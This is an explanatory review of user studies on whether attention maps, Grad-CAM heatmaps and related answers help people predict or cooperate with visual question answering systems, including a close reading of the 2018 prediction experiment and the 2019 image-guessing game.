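# Do attention maps help people work with visual question answering systems?

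## What an attention map shows and how its help to people is measured

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a free-form question in natural language and returns an answer in words. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out the task in this form in *VQA*, and most later work has kept it. They had in mind people with impaired sight and intelligence analysts, who want a particular fact from a picture. They asked crowd workers (people who do small paid jobs online) to stump a "smart robot" with questions that any human could answer from the image. This produced about 760,000 questions, and ten people answered each one. A system's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave the same answer, and part marks if one or two did. Nearly nine in ten answers are a single word, so systems of that period treated the task as a choice from a fixed list, usually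 the 1,000 most frequent answers.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, paired with the question "What color is the fire hydrant?" Both "red" and "yellow and red" are reasonable answers.

A system can also answer "red" without using the hydrant. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2015 dataset "yes" is the answer to 55.86% of yes/no questions and "2" is the most common answer to questions about number. A system that reproduces those frequencies scores well with little use of the image. To discourage this, a later version of the dataset pairs similar images that need different answers. In one pair, the answer to the hydrant question is "red" for one image and "black" for the other.

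An attention map is a heatmap of the weights that a model itself puts on regions of an image while it computes an answer. The argument for showing people these maps is that they seem to reveal what the answer is based on. If the weight is on a hydrant in the image, the answer supposedly came from the hydrant, and a person who sees the map can judge how far to trust the answer. Experiments are needed to test whether seeing the maps improves people's performance at any task.

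### From scores to a heatmap

Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, built an early and fairly simple system of this kind. It rescales the image to 448 by 448 pixels and passes it through an image-recognition network, which divides it into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describes each cell, a patch 32 pixels square, with 512 numbers. A second network turns the question into a list of numbers as well. A small trained layer combines the two and gives every cell a score, which is high when the contents of the cell fit the question. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

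$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of cell $i$ and the sum runs over all the cells.

Suppose there were only three regions, the hydrant's body, its cap and the background, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system blends the descriptions of the regions in those proportions. If one number in each description stood for redness, and it was 0.9 for the body, 0.1 for the cap and 0.2 for the background, the blend would have a redness of about 0.64, compared with 0.40 for a plain average. Later layers combine the blend with the question and choose an answer. Yang and colleagues' system does this weighting twice. When asked what is sitting in the basket on a bicycle, it spreads its weights over the bicycle, basket and dogs in the first round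 and concentrates them on the dogs in the second.

To draw the map, Yang and colleagues enlarge the 14 by 14 grid of weights to the size of the image and blur it. The smooth shading in the published pictures is therefore computed from 196 numbers, and any detail finer than a 32-pixel patch comes from the enlarging and blurring.

The weights always add up to one, so a photograph with no hydrant in it still gets a complete map. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. The heatmap therefore shows how regions rank against one another, but not how sure the system is. It also doesn't show what happens after the regions are blended, in the layers that choose the answer.

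Much can go wrong in those later layers. Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their system's answers that had been marked wrong. In 22 cases the attention was on the wrong region, and in 42 it was on the right region but the answer was still wrong. Another 31 answers were arguably acceptable, and in 5 the dataset's own label was wrong. That leaves 64 real errors, and in about two thirds of them the map was in the right place. The system's designers did the sorting, and they looked at only one system on one dataset, so the exact fraction may not hold elsewhere. Still, it is large enough to matter to anyone who hopes to catch errors by looking at the map.

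A system may also produce more than one attention map for an answer. In *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2016) put weights on both the image and the words of the question at three levels (single words, phrases and the whole question), so each answer comes with three image maps. When Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this system with people in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, they used the map from the whole-question level. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) observe that choosing a map gets harder as the number of attention layers grows, and models built on the Transformer architecture have many.

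### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a similar-looking heatmap by another route, and it needs no attention weights inside the model. The user picks an answer, say "red", and the method works out how strongly the score of that answer depends on the image features in each place. Those features come as a stack of grids, or feature maps, each of which records where in the image a certain visual pattern turned up. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map and $y^c$ for the score of answer $c$ before softmax. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score changes when the value in cell $(i,j)$ of that map changes. Selvaraju and colleagues average it over the $Z$ cells of the map:

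$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

They then add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its average, and set every negative total to zero, which is what the function ReLU does:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to red surfaces and another to yellow ones, and the averages for the answer "red" are 0.5 and −0.2. A cell on the hydrant's body, with values of 3 and 0 in the two maps, gets 1.5. A cell on the cap, with values of 0 and 4, gets −0.8, which is set to zero, so the attention map highlights the body but not the cap. With the real photograph, Selvaraju and colleagues got a map that highlighted the red body for "red", the yellow cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red".

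The system computes built-in attention weights as part of working out its answer. A Grad-CAM map is a simplified measurement made afterwards, and there is one for every possible answer, including answers the system did not give. The term "saliency map" covers both, along with any other heatmap of the input regions that supposedly matter to an output. In the hydrant example, the map for "yellow" looks just as reasonable as the one for "red", so a person who sees only the map for the system's chosen answer would see a sensible map whichever of the two it chose.

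### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how sensible an explanation looks to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what caused the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) say that researchers often confuse the two. They think this is dangerous because a judge who reads a convincing but false explanation of why a program predicts reoffending may be worse off than one who has no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that it does not depend on the model being right. A definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes explicit that a sound argument for the correct answer need not describe how the model reached it.

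A map can be faithful to how the system reached its answer without looking right to a person, and the reverse is also possible. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that their system, asked for the color of a small object such as a soda can, may answer with the dominant color of the scene. If it answered "red" to the hydrant question because a red wall fills the photograph, a faithful map would highlight the wall. That map would look absurd, but it would be useful because viewers could see from it that the answer was right only by luck. A map that highlighted the hydrant would look right but misrepresent how the system reached its answer.

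Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical case in which an unfaithful map helps people. A text system highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Better performance therefore cannot establish that a map is faithful. This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether maps help people, because an unfaithful map can still help, at least while it happens to correlate with correct answers.

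Tests of faithfulness don't involve people. They change the model's input and measure how its output changes. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much an image classifier's score moved, and compared the result with the Grad-CAM maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would be a perfect match. Rival methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220. Reich and colleagues use a similar test for VQA, running the model with all the objects in the image, with only the objects relevant to the question, and with only the irrelevant ones. They count an answer as well grounded if it stays the same with the relevant objects alone and changes with the irrelevant ones alone. If the question is what color a hydrant is, for example, the model should still answer "red" when only the hydrant is left, and should change its answer when only the hydrant is removed.

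They then ranked the objects by importance in three ways, for one model, and checked each ranking against human annotations of what was relevant. For well-grounded answers, the match was 60.9% for attention, 29.8% for a method that leaves out one object at a time, and 10.4% for Grad-CAM. Attention's higher match does not make it the most faithful of the three, because agreement with what people consider relevant is closer to a measure of plausibility. For badly grounded answers, attention's match fell to 26.6%, so its weights did carry some information about what the model was using. Grad-CAM's match fell only slightly, to 8.5%.

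Researchers disagree about which method is most faithful. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) summarizes earlier experiments and ranks methods that change the input above both attention and Grad-CAM. Reich and colleagues cite results for their particular model in which attention is as faithful as leaving objects out. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights amount to an explanation at all.

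### What the user tests ask people to do

The easiest test is to ask people to rate how good an explanation seems or how much they trust the system that gave it. These ratings matter to designers because people may ignore an aid they dislike. But they measure how plausible an explanation seems, and they can favor the less helpful explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether the fat content of a plate of food passed a given level, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI explained its advice with either pictures of similar plates or a list of ingredients. People trusted and preferred the lists, but they caught the AI's mistakes better with the pictures. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used text and tabular data and asked people to predict a model's output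 on an edited input. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped. Neither experiment used a VQA system, but there is no obvious reason why ratings of heatmaps would be more reliable.

In correctness prediction, a person guesses whether the system will answer, or has answered, correctly. This tests part of the person's mental model, which is their understanding of what the system can and cannot do. Someone can score well by noticing that the system has trouble with cluttered photographs, even if they have no idea what it will answer. Answer prediction is more demanding because the person has to guess the exact answer. It would help to know, for example, that the system tends to answer "white" to questions about color, even when the photograph clearly shows a red hydrant.

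When people are asked to predict a system's answer, a map shown beside the test item can give that answer away. If Grad-CAM highlights the yellow cap, "yellow" is a good guess even for someone who understands nothing about the system. Hase and Bansal criticize three earlier studies, including the 2018 VQA experiment, for explaining the same items that people had to predict. They show explanations only for separate practice examples. Their criticism is fair for most of the 2018 experiment's conditions, but one showed maps only during practice.

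Buçinca and colleagues object more broadly that prediction tests force people to attend to the explanation, when someone with a job to finish may hardly glance at it. In their prediction task, people preferred the pictures of similar plates, but this preference reversed when people had to make the decision themselves.

Some experimenters give the person and the system a shared task, such as finding one hidden image among many by asking questions about it, and measure how well the pair does. This measure comes closest to what a buyer would want to know. But the cause of a good or bad result is hard to identify, because the result depends on the quality of the answers, the person's skill and the effect of the map.

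In the remaining test, people check the system's answer and decide whether to accept it. Anyone who can see the hydrant can check "red" without help, so the test is most informative when the question is hard for the person too. It also needs separate scores for right and wrong answers. If a system gets 75 out of 100 answers right and people accept 80% of its answers whether or not they are right, they accept 60 right answers and reject 5 wrong ones, for 65 good decisions. If a reassuring map then leads them to accept 90% in the same way, they make 70 good decisions. Their accuracy has risen by five percentage points, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong answers, has risen from 20 cases to 22.5.

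### Baselines, control groups and null results

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a person could score without thinking. Chandrasekaran and colleagues calculate that always guessing "correct" in the 2018 correctness-prediction test scores 58.29%. People with no practice and no map reached 62.66%, about four points higher. In answer prediction, the baseline depends on the guessing rule. Always giving the system's most common answer, "no", scores 13.4%, while giving its most common answer to each question scores 31.43%. Experimenters can also address the problem in advance. Hase and Bansal balanced their items by whether the model was right, so that nobody could do well by working out the true answer and assuming the model would agree.

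A study can isolate the effect of an attention map by comparing people who see the system with the map to people who see the same system without it. Buçinca and colleagues had three groups in their decision task: one with no AI, one with the AI's recommendation alone, and one with the recommendation and an explanation. If they had run only the first and third groups, any gain could have come from the recommendation rather than the explanation.

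That is a between-subjects design, with different people in each condition. Because people vary a lot in skill, it needs many participants to detect a small effect. In a within-subjects design, each person goes through several conditions and is compared with themselves. This removes much of that variation but introduces effects of order and practice. Buçinca and colleagues used this design within their third group, where everyone saw both kinds of explanation in an order that varied from person to person. Hase and Bansal tested people before and after they saw explanations, so practice may explain some of any improvement. The 2018 experimenters could not reuse people, because anyone who had learned how the system behaves in one condition would take that knowledge into the next.

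Many of the results on attention maps are null results, meaning that the experimenters found no statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that the maps had no effect. In one of Hase and Bansal's text conditions, which combined several kinds of explanation, accuracy rose by 3.80 points (95% confidence interval ±11.09, p = .486). If the explanations did nothing, a change at least this large would turn up almost half the time. But the interval runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 15, so the result is also compatible with a large benefit. The same study did detect a gain of 11.25 points (±8.83) for LIME, a method that lists the most influential features, on tables of data about people's incomes. An experiment of that size can detect large effects but will usually miss one of three or four points.

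To support the claim that maps make no difference, an experiment needs an interval for the difference between groups that is narrow enough to exclude any gain worth having, and its designers should decide beforehand how large that gain is. Overlap between the two groups' own intervals is not enough. If one group scores 70% and another 76%, each give or take 4 points, their intervals (66 to 74 and 72 to 80) overlap. But the 6-point difference has a margin of the square root of 4² + 4², or about 5.7, so its interval just excludes zero.

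## Predicting a model's failures and answers: the 2018 crowd-worker study

Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to predict when a VQA system would be wrong and what it would answer. Fifty practice examples with feedback made the workers much better at both tasks, but attention maps, Grad-CAM maps and a display of the system's confidence made no statistically significant difference. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) had already reported much of the same experiment, with some details that the later paper omits.

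### How the experiment worked

The experimenters' system, which they called Vicki, was the co-attention model of Lu and colleagues. It was trained on the 248,349 training questions of the 2015 dataset and picked each answer from a list of 1,000. To compute its attention, the version they used first summarizes the question, then uses the summary to weight the regions of the image, and finally uses the weighted image to weight the words of the question. Lu and colleagues report an accuracy of 60.5% with the same image-recognition network. People score about 83% on the same dataset.

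In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues first checked what people expect of a VQA system by having 88 workers guess whether it would answer correctly on 1,000 pairs of images and questions. The workers guessed "correct" 75.46% of the time, but the system was right on only 61.52% of the pairs. They often expected it to get counting questions right, which VQA systems of that time handled badly. Their guesses were right 59.88% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by guessing "correct" every time. Still, they could tell the system's successes from its failures slightly better than chance. When successes and failures count equally, the workers scored 54.24%, while always guessing "correct" scores 50%.

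The main experiment used seven common questions, which asked about the number of people in the picture, the color of an umbrella, the kind of animal, the type of room, the time, whether it was raining, and what people were doing. Each question came with 100 images. Each worker did one task with one question and saw all 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. For correctness prediction, the images were ones that people had asked the question about. For answer prediction, they were random, and the experimenters cite earlier research in which about 79% of such random pairings made no sense. If the question is about the color of an umbrella and the photograph has none, the system still has to pick one of its 1,000 answers, and the worker has to guess which.

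After each practice guess, workers in the feedback groups saw whether the system had been right or, in the answer prediction task, what it had answered. They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier images. They got no feedback during the test. Workers earned an average of $3 plus a $0.44 bonus for good predictions. Correctness prediction took about 10 minutes and answer prediction about 24.

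The experimenters also gave some workers one of three aids and told them to use it as a hint. The simplest was a bar chart that showed the system's confidence in its five most likely answers, but not the answers. One bar much taller than the others suggested that the system was right. The attention-map aid included one map of the system's weights over the image and another that colored the words of the question by weight. The Grad-CAM aid showed a map for the system's most confident answer.

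In 2017 the aids appeared in both practice and test, always with feedback during practice, so the feedback may already have taught people whatever the aids could. For the 2018 paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore added groups who got no feedback and saw an aid only in the test. They also added groups who had feedback and an aid during practice but no aid in the test, to see whether the aids help people form a mental model they can later use without them.

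In correctness prediction, workers without an aid were right 62.66% of the time without feedback and 75.75% with it. In answer prediction, feedback raised accuracy from 21.27% to 51.11%. None of the aids made a significant difference in any of the three arrangements. In the 2017 version, workers with an aid did slightly worse at answer prediction than workers with feedback alone.

Hase and Bansal object to this design because an explanation shown beside a test item can give the answer away. Their objection makes the result more surprising, since the Grad-CAM maps were for the answer that workers were trying to guess and still produced no detectable gain.

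### What people learned from feedback

The system's answers followed patterns that a person could learn by watching it. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, had measured some of these patterns in the same model. They used 263 questions, each paired with at least 25 images. For 42% of these questions, the model gave the same answer for at least half of the images. When given only the first half of a question, it gave the same answer as for the full question 49% of the time. Its answers also depended more on the question than on the image.

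When asked "Is it raining?", the system often answered "no" whatever the photograph showed, and workers predicted its answers considerably better once feedback had shown them this. For "What time is it?" they learned to choose answers such as "daytime" rather than a clock time. For "How many people are there?" they found that the system didn't really count, but based its number on the general layout of the scene. For colors, the system tended to give the dominant color in the picture, and one worker concluded that "she just goes for the brightest color in the pic." Chandrasekaran and colleagues show a set of photographs without grass for which the system always answered "blue" to "What color is the grass?"

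Someone who always gave the system's most common answer to each question would score 31.43% in answer prediction. Workers who received feedback scored almost 20 points higher, so they must also have learned something about which images lead to which answers.

An attention map doesn't show these habits. If the system answers "no" to "Is it raining?" regardless of the photograph, the map still highlights something, perhaps the sky, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that the system had checked the sky for rain. When Lu and colleagues retrained their model without any attention to the image, its accuracy on the validation questions fell only from 57.0% to 54.8%, so the image weights had a rather small effect on this model's accuracy. A worker who had both feedback and an aid noticed that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly."

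The gain in correctness prediction is harder to interpret, because each worker saw only one question. Suppose the system was right on 80% of the images for three of the questions and on 42% for the other four. Always guessing "correct" would then score about 58%, close to the real figure. But if workers noticed during practice whether the system was usually right or wrong on their question, and made that same guess every time, they would average about 67% without learning anything about individual images. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't report this baseline for correctness prediction. This shortcut probably doesn't explain the whole 13-point gain, since a program they trained on the words of the question and features of the image reached only 65%, about 11 points below the workers with feedback. But it may explain some of the gain, and it would be much less useful to someone who asks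 a new question each time.

The 2017 version also tested a different way to practice. Fourteen workers saw groups of 4 to 16 images for which the system had given the same answer, and guessed that answer. They were right 68.7% of the time during practice, compared with 49.3% for workers who practiced on single images. But they did worse in the test, which used single images for everyone, scoring 41.6% against 51.1%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that looking for what a group of images had in common kept people from noticing details of individual images.

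Practice has also helped some users of a more recent kind of system. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people machine translations of spoken French and asked them to decide which sentences to send to a professional so that a question-answering program would get the right answer. Over 16 questions, people with intermediate or fluent French got better at picking out the harmful errors, but people with only basic French did not. One group of 15 saw likely errors highlighted. Their accuracy rose, but they came to rely too much on the highlights and learned less about the system. Unlike an attention map, the highlights came from a program that had the correct English text and marked actual mistakes.

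Practice can also fail to help people predict a model's output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), a study of text models, participants could edit examples during practice and watch the model's predictions and explanations change. Afterwards they did only slightly better than guessing, whether or not they had seen explanations. The VQA system may have been unusually easy to learn because it gave so few different answers to each question.

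### Programs that predict the system's errors

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained programs to do correctness prediction, which gives some idea of how much information the aids contained.

| What the program received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the top answer, with one cut-off | 60% |
| Confidence in the top five answers | 61.43% |
| Words of the question and features of the image | 65% |
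| Words of the question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| Confidence in all 1,000 answers | 81% |

The experimenters warn against using these figures to compare people with machines, because the programs learned from about 81,000 examples and the workers from 50. They draw no conclusions about which is more capable. It is safer to compare the programs with one another.

The confidence bars showed workers the same five numbers that one program received. Even after training on tens of thousands of examples, that program was only about three percentage points more accurate than always guessing "correct". The bars contained little to learn from, so it isn't surprising that they didn't help.

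The program with the full list of 1,000 confidences did far better, probably in part because the list shows which answer the system will give. If the top answer is "2", for instance, the question is probably about counting, and the system is bad at counting. Workers in the correctness test did not have that information. In 2017 the experimenters suggested showing people this program's score as a separate aid, but they left testing it to future work.

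The Grad-CAM maps do seem to have contained some information about whether the system was right, but the workers didn't manage to use it. A program that received the map along with the question was right 73.14% of the time, eight percentage points more than one that received general image features instead of the map. The experimenters don't report results for a program that had only the question, so the map's exact contribution is unclear.

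The number of examples may explain why, since a program can find a weak regularity in 81,000 maps, while a person who sees 50 is likely to find false ones. Suppose someone considers ten features of a map, such as the size of the highlighted area or its distance from the center, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to correlate with errors by chance. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The experimenters tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see false patterns in the aids.

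### How much the null result rules out

The total of 280 workers sounds large, but they were spread over two tasks and many conditions. The 2018 paper doesn't give the number in each. The 2017 version had two workers per question, or 14 per condition, and its averages for workers with and without feedback are identical to those in the later paper, so these are evidently the same people. (The 2017 text puts the number of workers in the feedback comparison at 28, but its overall total of 415 adds up only if there were 56, which is 14 in each of four groups.)

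A study with 14 people per group is likely to detect only a large effect. A worker whose true accuracy is 75.75% will vary by about 6 points from one set of 50 items to another by chance. The average of 14 such workers varies by about 1.6 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 2.3. Experiments are usually planned to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain, which here would require a gain of more than 6 points. This is the best case because it assumes that the workers are equally skilled and the questions equally hard. If scores within a group had a standard deviation of 10 points, the gain would have to be about 11.

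Feedback had effects of 13 and 30 points, which were large enough to detect in groups of this size. An aid that added 5 points to correctness prediction would probably have gone unnoticed, although that is more than a third of what feedback added. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also base their conclusion on the overlap between the groups' 95% intervals, but groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. However, if every aid had consistently added 5 points, most of the comparisons should have favored the aids, and in 2017 the workers with aids did slightly worse at answer prediction. The experiment is good evidence against a benefit as large as that of feedback, and weaker evidence against a modest one.

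The choice of questions also favored feedback over the aids. For simplicity, the experimenters gave each worker the same question 100 times, which makes default answers easy to spot. In ordinary use people ask different questions, and what they learn from one may not carry over to the next. An attention map is new for each image, so it might compare better with feedback when questions vary. Results from the groups without feedback can't show whether it would, because those workers saw the maps only in the test and never found out whether the system had been right, so they had no chance to learn how to read the maps.

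A more serious limitation is that workers in the correctness test never saw the system's answer. The experimenters had a good reason to hide it, since workers could easily have checked it against the photograph. But a map is hard to interpret without the answer. If the question is about a hydrant and the weights are on a red wall, the answer "red" is suspicious, while "yellow" would suggest some other fault. Workers couldn't tell these cases apart, and they learned from feedback only whether the unseen answer was right.

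The experiment therefore tests whether maps help people predict errors before they have the system's answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give identifying a bird's species as an example of when a person would need such a system, but they didn't test that situation, in which the person has the system's answer and can't check it by eye. They proposed cooperative games as a next step, and Chandrasekaran (2019), in *Towards natural human-AI interactions in vision and language*, later reported evidence that explanations help lay people work with a model on a shared task.

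The model dates from 2016 and was trained on a dataset that rewards default answers. The winner of that year's VQA competition, a more accurate model, had similar habits. Agrawal and colleagues found that for 40% of questions it gave the same answer to at least half the images, nearly the same share as the model in this study. In informal tests, the 2017 experimenters also found that people's ability to predict one VQA model carried over to another. The null result therefore probably holds for other systems of that generation. It is much less informative about a system that depends more on the image, because the highlighted regions could have more to do with whether the answer is right. A present-day vision-language model also writes its answers freely, so a person can't learn to predict them by narrowing down a list of 1,000.

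## Finding a hidden image with a model's help: the 2019 guessing game

In the 2018 correctness test, workers never saw the VQA system's answers. In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) showed people the answers and asked them to use those answers to find a hidden image. They report that players won more often when the system also displayed its answers to related questions. Attention maps alone made no statistically significant difference, which matches the earlier null result.

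The game is a version of GuessWhich, which Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (2017). In GuessWhich, a person asks a chatbot nine questions about a secret image, then clicks on images in a pool until they find it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared two versions of the chatbot over 560 games. One had extra training that made it better at the game when its partner was another program, but they found no significant difference between the two with human partners. An improvement measured without people may therefore not help people, and the same could be true of an explanation that scores well on automatic tests.

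### A round of the game

Ray and colleagues' system picks a secret image at random from a pool of 1,500 and shows it to the player among others that look similar. In the main experiment, the player saw five images in total and started with 10 points. The player can ask any question about the secret image but loses one point for each. The player keeps the remaining points if they pick the right image and scores zero otherwise.

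In one round, an answer suggested that the hidden image contained a toilet, and the fourth image had the most prominent one. A player with only the answer would probably have chosen that image and scored nothing. But the system's answers to related questions suggested it also detected a toilet in the fifth image, probably because it mistook a bathtub or sink for one. The player asked whether there was a sink, then correctly chose the fifth image. If the player asked only those two questions, they finished with 8 points.

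The player in this round had to work out which of the five images would make this system give this answer, which is a form of answer prediction. Even a wrong answer can identify the secret image if the player can tell which image would have caused it. The preprint of *Can You Explain That?* has another example, in which the explanations show that the system has detected a partly hidden person inside a train. Without them, a player might have assumed that the system had not detected the person and ruled that image out.

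The system chooses each answer from a list of 3,000. In the main experiment, it put attention weights on both a grid of cells and 100 regions that a detector had proposed as likely objects, and players saw a map of each kind. For the related answers, a program searches a later version of the VQA dataset for five questions close in meaning to the player's question and the system's answer, and the system answers them. The program rejects questions that share too many words with the player's question, because a paraphrase would add little.

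If the system answers that a hydrant is red, for example, a related question might be whether the picture contains a hydrant. An answer of "no" would be a good reason to distrust "red". Related answers are an unusual kind of explanation because they are further samples of the system's behavior, not descriptions of how it computed the original answer. The player has to judge whether they are correct and consistent.

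### When players chose whether to see explanations

In Ray and colleagues' first experiment, about 60 people in six teams competed for cash prizes. Each game had 20 images, and players could give up two extra points per question to see explanations. They won 47% of the 157 games in which they used explanations at least once, and 28% of the 49 games in which they never did (p = 0.019).

Players chose when to use explanations, so games with and without them may have differed in other ways. Better players or more careful teams may have used them more. Players also used them in 61.2% of games in the first half of play and 91.3% in the second, so 40 of the 49 games without explanations came from the first half, when everyone had less practice. If practice alone had raised the win rate by 20 percentage points between the halves, games with explanations would have come out about 8 points ahead even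 if the explanations did nothing. Practice would have had to add about 45 points to produce the whole gap, so it is unlikely to be the only cause.

The p-value also assumes that the 206 games were independent, but only six teams played them. Teammates probably shared tactics, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Another problem is that the explanations contained extra clues. Players saw attention maps for all 20 images, but related answers only for the secret image, along with a list of objects and scenes that the system had detected in it. Players would normally have lost five points for five more answers about the secret image, but here they lost two. They may have used explanations to get these clues, and won more often because they knew more about the image, without understanding the system any better. The rising use of explanations does show that players came to think they were worth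 the points.

### When the experimenters decided

The second experiment removed the choice. Ray and colleagues recruited 69 crowd workers, who played 1,469 games with five images each. They randomly assigned each worker to attention maps, related answers, both, or no explanations. Each worker played at least four sessions of five games. The three groups with explanations always started with a session without them, then alternated between sessions with and without. The explanations now covered all five images, so they no longer revealed information about only the secret image.

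| Group | First session, before any explanations | All sessions without explanations | Sessions with explanations | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 62.10% | 64.92% | 66.67% | 1.75 |
| Related answers | 65.45% | 64.54% | 71.48% | 6.94 |
| Both | 63.75% | 63.25% | 69.03% | 5.78 |

A player who guessed at random would win 20% of these games, so the answers alone were already a great help. Players with related answers also seem to have needed fewer questions. Their average score was 6.8, compared with 6.03 without explanations, which corresponds to about 3.2 questions per game instead of about 4. (These averages must leave out the zeros for lost games. With the zeros included, someone who won 71.48% of games could average at most 6.4, even with only one question per game.)

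Ray and colleagues report improvements of 10.33 points for related answers (p = 0.0019), 7.88 for both together (p = 0.03) and 5.52 for attention maps (p = 0.1). These are larger than the gains in the table. They measured them against 61.15%, the first-session win rate of all workers, including the group that never saw explanations. The related-answers group won 65.45% of its games in that session, before it saw any explanations, so about 4 of its 10.33 points can't be due to them.

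The 6.94-point gain within the group is a fairer estimate, but less certain. If the games were independent, a gain of this size would need about 350 games with related answers and 350 without to be significant at the usual 5% level. That is nearly half of all the games in the experiment, and this was only one of four groups. Ray and colleagues don't give the group sizes, but unless this group was much larger than the others, its result alone is only suggestive.

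The experiment is even less able to show that related answers work better than maps. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the effect of maps would run from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 11. The gain from related answers was about 5 points larger than the gain from maps, but the margin of error on that difference would be about 14 points either way. Players with both aids gained slightly less than players with related answers alone, but that difference is also too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

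Random assignment makes the groups comparable, apart from chance differences, which can be large with about 17 workers per group. It doesn't make the sessions with and without explanations comparable, because every worker started without explanations and practice could favor the later sessions. Ray and colleagues found no reliable improvement over time among workers who never saw explanations. However, if the first and third sessions had the same number of games, the figures for the attention-map group imply that its win rate without maps rose from about 62% to about 68%, slightly above its win rate with maps. That rise could have come from practice or luck, and it is about as large as the effects the experiment was meant to detect.

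Ray and colleagues don't report a comparison of the groups in their second session, when some had just received explanations and others hadn't. That comparison would have made full use of the randomization.

### Why related answers might help more than maps

Ray and colleagues suggest that related answers help more, if they really do, partly because text is easier to take in than a heatmap. A heatmap of a bathroom might highlight a white object in the corner, but the player still has to guess how the system identified it. A related answer can name the object, for example "toilet". This explanation is plausible, although players had 25 related answers to read per question, five for each of five images. The researchers didn't test how easily players read either kind of explanation.

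Related answers can also reveal a mistake by contradicting each other. If one answer is that a hydrant is red and another is that there is no hydrant, the player can tell that at least one is wrong without seeing the secret image. An attention map can't reveal mistakes this way, because it contains no statement that could contradict the answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found some support for this idea with text. In their study, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model's responses. Written explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. But when an explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on wrong answers than they did with a consistent explanation or none. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions,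 and these arose naturally, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious. The result also suggests that if a system makes the same mistake in all its related answers, their agreement could make a wrong answer more convincing.

The last reason Ray and colleagues give is that the quality of related answers tracks the quality of the main answer slightly better than the quality of attention maps does. They asked three other workers to rate the answers and explanations for the secret image. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.37 for related answers and 0.33 for attention maps. Squaring these gives 0.14 and 0.11, so either kind of explanation accounts for only a small part of the variation in whether the answer was right. The difference between the correlations is too small to account for much of a difference in win rates, and with a thousand ratings of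 each kind it would be about one standard error, well within the range of chance.

Related answers may also give the player more information about the other four images. In the bathroom round, the useful discovery was that the system detected a toilet in an image without an obvious one. If the system makes the same mistake in its related answers as in its main answer, the player can match that mistake to an image. If the explanations helped this way, the benefit might not carry over to someone checking a single answer about a single photograph.

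### Explanations that players found helpful

After each question, players rated how much the explanation was helping them, from "completely confusing" to "helping a lot". They won significantly more often in games where they gave the highest rating. With lower ratings, they did about as well as without explanations or slightly worse. Attention maps helped only slightly, even when players gave them the highest rating. The gains were largest when players gave that rating to related answers.

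The players gave these ratings before they knew whether they had won, so winning can't have raised the ratings. But a clear, correct answer that rules out four of the five images makes a win more likely, and probably also makes the accompanying explanation seem helpful. Ray and colleagues checked that the images were about as similar to one another in the games with the highest ratings as in those with the lowest. This rules out image similarity as the reason some games were easier, but answer quality could still have affected both the ratings and the wins.

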